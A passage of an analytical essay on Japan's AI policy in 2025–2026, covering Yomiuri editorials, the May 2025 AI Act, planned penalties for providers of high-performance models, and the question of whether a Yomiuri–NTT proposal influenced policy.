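The Yomiuri gave some of the government's reasons. It cited Cabinet Office figures that only 27% of Japanese respondents had used AI services, compared with 81% in China and 69% in the United States, and it recalled the slow handling of relief payments during the pandemic. The government wanted people to "give it a try first". Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) later reported that the draft plan set targets of raising personal use of generative AI to 50% and eventually to 80%, and of attracting 1 trillion yen in private investment.

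The editorial went into less detail on the economic argument, which is the strongest part of the government's case. Cabinet Office (2026), a draft revision of the plan, presents AI as an answer to population decline, low domestic investment and stagnant wages. According to Cabinet Office slides from July 2026, the working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about a fifth in thirty years, or some 15 million people. The slides also show that business investment has stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen over the same period, and that real wages per person have risen by about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States. Citing a Mizuho report, Cabinet Office officials estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

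The Yomiuri asked who would want to live in a society where many people lose their jobs to AI. The government sees saving the labour of 12 million workers as relief for employers who can't find staff. Both could be right, since the shortage and the job losses may occur in different places. A rural care home can't hire a redundant Tokyo office worker who doesn't want to move. The slides give a national total, which doesn't show where either would occur, and the editorial gave no estimate of its own.

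The two sides also disagree about why people in Japan use AI so little. In 2024 the LDP argued that organisations were afraid of breaking rules, so more rules would slow them down. The Yomiuri argued that the public won't accept AI if the government plays down its dangers, which implies that good regulation would increase AI use. Neither offered much evidence. Fear of rules may matter more to companies, and distrust more to individuals.

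The criticism about concrete measures became somewhat weaker within two months. By December the draft plan included doubling the staff of the government-affiliated body that checks AI safety, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The draft would also loosen the rules on personal information to help AI developers, so the Yomiuri's worry about the plan's priorities still had some basis.

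### The December 2025 proposals

On 16 December 2025, a week before the cabinet approved the plan, the Yomiuri published policy proposals on generative AI, this time without NTT as a co-author. The accompanying editorial, The Japan News' *Generative AI Proposals* (2025), began with fraud and false information, as the two earlier ones had, but drew a different conclusion. It argued that Japan itself must take the lead in developing AI and spreading its use, because a society that lives with AI needs high ethical standards. It urged the government to play an active part.

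At the finance minister's press conference that morning, a reporter summarised the proposals as calling for autonomy in AI development through domestically produced AI, and for AI that reflects the ethics and values of Japanese society (Mondo Visione, *Press Conference By KATAYAMA Satsuki, Japan Minister Of Finance*, 2025).

The case for autonomy can be made without appealing to values, because a country that relies on foreign models has little say if a supplier raises its prices, withdraws a product or falls under another government's export controls. Japanese regulators can also put more pressure on a developer in Tokyo than on one in California. Fraud is a less convincing reason to develop domestic AI, since swindlers can use any model in the world and are unlikely to choose the one with the highest ethical standards.

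The argument about values had appeared in the Yomiuri's news pages three weeks earlier. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan plans to build an AI system* (2025) reported that a ministry wanted a system for testing the reliability of AI models, partly because models trained mainly on English are said to answer according to Western values. The ministry would work out which models were "reliable" by Japanese standards and urge companies and public offices to prefer them. The plan went beyond safety testing into support for Japanese industry, since a state research institute might produce extra training data to help correct faults in Japanese companies' models.

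One can reasonably expect a model to know how Japanese people address a superior or divide an inheritance. Values are harder, because people in Japan disagree about them. For example, the public has argued for decades about whether to change the law requiring married couples to share a surname. A model built to express "Japanese values" on the question would have to take a side or present both sides, and a good foreign model can already present both sides. If officials decide which answers count as reliable, they also gain some influence over what citizens read, a risk that a newspaper might be expected to raise.

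Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama, who also oversees financial services, welcomed the idea without committing the government to anything, but then talked about efficiency. She said AI for regional lending to small Japanese firms would naturally work differently from AI for the same purpose in the United States or Germany, and that such systems would make her officials' work easier. She hoped that the Yomiuri would take the lead and that all media outlets would "overcome their editorial differences to work together".

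In 2024, the Yomiuri and NTT concentrated on where the law should restrict generative AI, not on which country it came from. In December 2025, the Yomiuri made the developer's nationality central and treated the spread of AI as a goal in itself. Two months earlier, it had called a policy of solely promoting AI "far too simplistic". One can support both development and regulation, but the Yomiuri's emphasis had moved considerably closer to the government's. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) devotes a section to strengthening Japan's capacity to develop AI.

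Domestic AI could also benefit the Yomiuri commercially. Japanese developers need good Japanese text, and newspaper archives are among the best sources of it. If the government pays for such data, as the newspaper association had asked three weeks earlier, publishers will gain a large customer. If developers rely on the 2018 exception instead, the Yomiuri will have campaigned for an industry that uses its articles without paying.

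### The 2026 editorial and the wider press

In April 2026 the Yomiuri returned to copyright in The Japan News' *AI-Generated Animation* (2026), which criticized people for using AI to edit scenes from animation and posting the results online. It called the practice unacceptable whatever the motive, warned that it would discourage creators and damage Japan's content industry, and asked for legal regulation. Copyright is the relevant law here, unlike in the case of investment fraud. But posting an altered version of somebody's film without permission is generally an infringement already. A new prohibition wouldn't by itself solve the harder problem of finding thousands of anonymous users and getting platforms to remove the clips quickly.

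Other newspapers were divided over the same choice between promotion and control. In *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, Maruyama counted and mapped the words that Japanese editorials used about the plan. The main division separated economic promotion from strict risk management and regulation. A second separated industrial concerns, such as skills and infrastructure, from individual rights and safety. The Yomiuri's October editorial belongs near the regulatory end of the first division. Its December editorial is harder to place because it calls for both ethical standards and a national industry.

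The demand for enforceable rules also crosses party lines. In August 2026 Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's daily, attacked the government's draft Principles Code for lacking legal force and penalties, under a headline that called generative AI regulation gutted. The conservative Yomiuri had made much the same objection to the AI bill seventeen months earlier. Akahata is a party organ and opposes the government on most things, so it risked nothing by criticizing the code. By late November 2026 the government was planning to add penalties to the AI Act, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

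## How far Japanese policy followed

By December 2026 Japan had one general AI law, which carried no penalties, and an outline for adding them. The penalties would cover part of what the Yomiuri and NTT meant by security. The government took other approaches to elections and copyright, and it was also removing legal obstacles to using AI. There is little sign that the joint proposal caused any of this.

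### The AI Act of May 2025

A study group under the government's AI Strategy Council did the preparatory work for the law. It began in July 2024, three months after the joint proposal, and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to the official summary. It released a draft interim report for comment in December 2024 and the final version on 4 February 2025. The group recommended combining existing laws with guidelines, and having the state investigate problems and advise companies.

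NTT was directly involved through its chief cybersecurity strategist, Mihoko Matsubara, one of 14 people on the Cabinet Office's membership list for the group. The list includes nobody from a newspaper, so the newspaper association had to use the public consultation, where it was one of 38 organisations to comment. The group's secretariat counted 4,557 comments in four weeks, 93% of them from individuals.

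Parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The news site 日本時事新聞 explained the act's main tool, Article 16, in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The state gathers information about AI and analyses cases in which its improper use has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice or information. Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with official measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing.

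The act therefore met neither of the joint proposal's demands for hard law. It was closer to the companies' general preference for soft law within a state framework, since it directs the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. But the LDP also favored this soft-law approach in 2024.

### Security and the planned penalties

The government used the AI Act's review clause sooner than one might have expected, and a seven-member working group began to reconsider the law on 28 October 2026. At the first meeting, members noted that Article 16 assumes somebody has already infringed people's rights. If a new model could help terrorists make a pathogen but nobody had yet tried, officials would have weak grounds for demanding information about the model.

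The group also found that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's report on the group's 18 November outline. The group didn't name the companies or describe the investigations. Even so, the finding is the best support so far for the Yomiuri's March 2025 doubt that developers would follow guidance nobody could enforce.

The working group wants to bind only providers of AI above a certain level of performance, and only for certain risks. These are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that seriously disrupts society. The rules would work in stages:

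1. The provider must take safety measures. According to a Kyodo News report relayed by IT之家, its AI would have to refuse questions about making biological weapons, for example, and the provider would have to stop it from breaking into other companies' servers.
2. The provider must report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information.
3. If the government finds the measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
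4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government issues an order.
5. A provider that defies the order faces a penalty, as does one that fails to report.

The group calls these penalties "indirect". A provider that released an unsafe model would breach its duty, but the government could punish it only if it then refused to report or obey. This protects companies from prosecution over honest mistakes in a field where nobody knows exactly which precautions work. The drawback is that enforcement is slow, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no order can recall every copy. Members discussed emergency orders, direct penalties and open models of unknown origin at the first meeting, but the November outline rules out direct penalties for developing or using AI.

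The group has not yet set a performance threshold. It looked at the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took at least 10^25 calculations, and at American state laws such as California's, which start at 10^26. One member argued that the amount of computing used in training would fall over time, so the law should also take into account what a model can do. The rules would cover foreign services that people in Japan use "to a certain extent", a phrase the group hasn't defined either.

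The size of the penalties is uncertain too. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals. Neither the 18 November outline nor the Jiji and Kyodo reports on the later outline give any sums. The figures are plausible, because Japan's 2024 law on large online platforms has the same maximum fine for companies. The fines would be small by European standards, since the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company the size of Google, 100 million yen is negligible, and it might worry more about being publicly named by the government, which Faisal also lists among the planned powers.

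None of this was law in early December 2026. The government's strategy panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November, and *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported that the government would finalise the bill "early" and send it to parliament. Faisal expects that to happen in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January.

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a "rigid approach" and asked the government not to impose duties before a product's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that a law that didn't reach foreign services would burden only domestic companies. The outline accommodates much of what they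 said, for example with commitments to align Japan's rules with foreign ones and protect trade secrets.

This is the closest the state has come to the joint proposal, which called for zones in which the law would limit the use of generative AI. But the working group considers it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and would instead place duties on the companies that supply it. The outline would not prohibit a government office from letting a chatbot draft its defence plans. The penalties also wouldn't apply to the fake investment advertisements and sexual images that the Yomiuri wrote about in 2025, because the group leaves such harms to existing laws and guidelines.

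The outline also differs from the companies' "B2B2X" idea, in which a business between the developer and the user would absorb the user's risks. The working group thinks the original provider should take the safety measures, and is wary of placing the same duties on a company that only builds another company's AI into its service. This approach would suit NTT when it resells other companies' models, but perhaps not as the developer of tsuzumi, if that model ever passed the threshold.

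### Elections

Since the revised AI Act would leave elections out, any limits on AI in campaigns have to come from election law or the rules for online platforms. Parliament took a small first step in March 2025. It amended the Public Offices Election Act, mainly to deal with indecent campaign posters, and added a clause promising further review of how people use the internet in elections. A bill on social media in campaigns followed in 2026.

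Unlike a rule on generative AI, a rule for social media platforms can cover a fake video of a candidate whether its maker used AI or ordinary editing software, and it doesn't restrict other uses of AI in campaigns. That makes it easier to reconcile with free speech than the zones in the joint proposal. But it works only if the platform acts within days, since a correction after the vote does little to help the candidate.

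Japan had begun to move this way before the joint proposal. The 2024 platform law requires the largest services to respond quickly when someone complains that a post infringes their rights. The cabinet approved the bill for the law on 1 March 2024, more than five weeks before the Yomiuri and NTT published the proposal.

### Copyright and the requests for soft law

The Principles Code of August 2026 addresses complaints from publishers and artists. It covers what generative AI companies disclose about their training data and how they protect intellectual property. Under its "comply or explain" approach, a company either follows a principle or explains why it doesn't.

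Japan already uses this method in its corporate governance code for listed companies. Shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can vote against the directors or sell their shares. A newspaper has no such power over an AI developer. It could sue and use the developer's disclosures as evidence, but proof that the developer used its articles won't win the case if the 2018 copyright exception covers the training. The Principles Code isn't law, so it can't change that exception.

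In their joint proposal, the Yomiuri and NTT asked for copyright protection that was enforceable in practice. The code doesn't provide this, because a company can satisfy it by explaining why it refuses to comply. The planned penalties won't help publishers either, because they don't cover copyright. But the Yomiuri and NTT also wanted to avoid excessive restrictions on AI development, and the government could fairly say that it respected that request.

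Policy matched the companies' milder requests more closely, though mostly because it was already moving in that direction. They wanted caution in schools, where the education ministry had already issued provisional guidelines on generative AI in July 2023, which it revised in December 2024. They also wanted stronger soft law that the government could update quickly. The communications and economy ministries plan to release a new edition of their AI Guidelines for Business in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The new edition would set out separate precautions for developers, providers and users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. For example, an agent should have as few permissions as possible, and people should be able to stop it when something goes wrong.

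### Removing obstacles to AI

While some officials were drafting penalties, others were loosening the law. In July 2026 parliament eased the limits on using personal data to develop AI and also strengthened the safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). In late November the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and it expects to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reports that the government will review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to allow wider use of AI.

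The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had prepared the argument for this in the spring. Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) made an "AI-driven state" a new national goal and called for redesigning industry, government and daily life on the assumption that AI exists. In one chapter of the full version, the party urged readers to stop asking how strict regulation should be and start designing trust.

The two movements conflict less than they seem to. A rule that requires a human to sign a form in ink does nothing to stop a cyberattack, so the government can repeal it and still regulate dangerous models. In June 2026, seven members of the reform council argued that reform should include creating or tightening rules where the risk warrants it, as well as relaxing them. The working group on the AI Act saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI.

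The planned penalties concern a few powerful models and a narrow set of dangers, while the review covers thousands of rules across the economy. Since the Yomiuri's complaints in 2025, the government has acted on the most extreme risks but is mostly moving toward looser regulation of everyday uses.

### Did the joint proposal have any influence?

Agreement between the joint proposal and these laws is weak evidence of influence, since two groups can reach the same conclusion separately. No government paper or parliamentary record seems to cite the proposal. It could still have had influence, because politicians rarely credit newspapers for their ideas and the Yomiuri has other ways of reaching the LDP. But if the proposal did shape the laws, there would probably be some trace of it in their content or in the choice of people who wrote them.

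The strongest personal link is with the communications ministry. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto and Tatsuya Kurosaka, the two Keio academics who acted as secretariat for the joint proposal, also sat on the ministry's expert panel on online information. The panel treated the attention economy as an underlying cause of false information, a theme it shares with the joint proposal. The panel's chairman, the legal scholar George Shishido, now chairs the working group on the AI Act.

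The panel began work in November 2023, five months before the joint proposal, so the proposal can't have brought Yamamoto and Kurosaka into government policymaking. Yamamoto more likely took the same ideas to the ministry and to the companies at about the same time. Neither man belongs to Shishido's current group, and the group's outline doesn't deal with the attention economy.

The companies' relationship with Keio also outlasted the joint proposal. The president of the Yomiuri chairs the advisory board of the university's X Dignity Center, which studies human dignity in a digital society, and the chairman of NTT is a member. In January 2026 the centre published a proposal on news organisations, a subject in which the Yomiuri's president has an obvious interest. The centre gives the two companies an academic partner whose work officials may take more seriously than a publisher's own demands,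 but nobody has shown that the relationship changed a policy decision.

The lawyers' outline that the LDP's project team heard in February 2024 is a much better match for the planned law.

| | Lawyers' outline, February 2024 | Joint proposal, April 2024 | Working group, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Designated developers of large models | Not stated | Providers of high-performance AI |
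| Scope | Models above a certain size or for certain purposes | Elections and security in particular | Cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected AI behaviour |
| Reports to the state | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Penalties | For failing to report or to obey an order | Not mentioned | For failing to report or to obey an order |

Three of the five people who wrote the outline, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, sit on the seven-member working group. Tonomura and Ikegai had also belonged to the study group behind the interim report. The outline is older than the Yomiuri and NTT's joint proposal, so the proposal can't have inspired it.

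The government had the same plan in 2025 but left the penalties out, so the plan doesn't explain why it acted in 2026. The working group said the danger had grown. It pointed to rising concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and models that behave unexpectedly. It also cited the companies that wouldn't cooperate, and the duties that California and the European Union already place on developers. Those foreign laws make it cheaper for companies to comply with a Japanese one, because they can reuse reports they already write for other regulators. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the review to an international audience on 9 November, at a French government conference on AI security.

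Deepfakes probably had little to do with this change, because the planned penalties don't cover them. Deepfakes are more likely to have prompted the work on election law. The fake Kishida video and the reports of foreign interference in the 2025 election would have put pressure on politicians even without the Yomiuri and NTT proposal.

The best remaining argument that the Yomiuri influenced policy is based on its editorials. The newspaper kept calling for binding rules after parliament had passed the AI Act, which may have made it easier for the LDP members who had wanted penalties to raise the subject again. By the autumn of 2026, however, officials had dealt with uncooperative companies themselves and had little need of the editorials to see that the law was weak.
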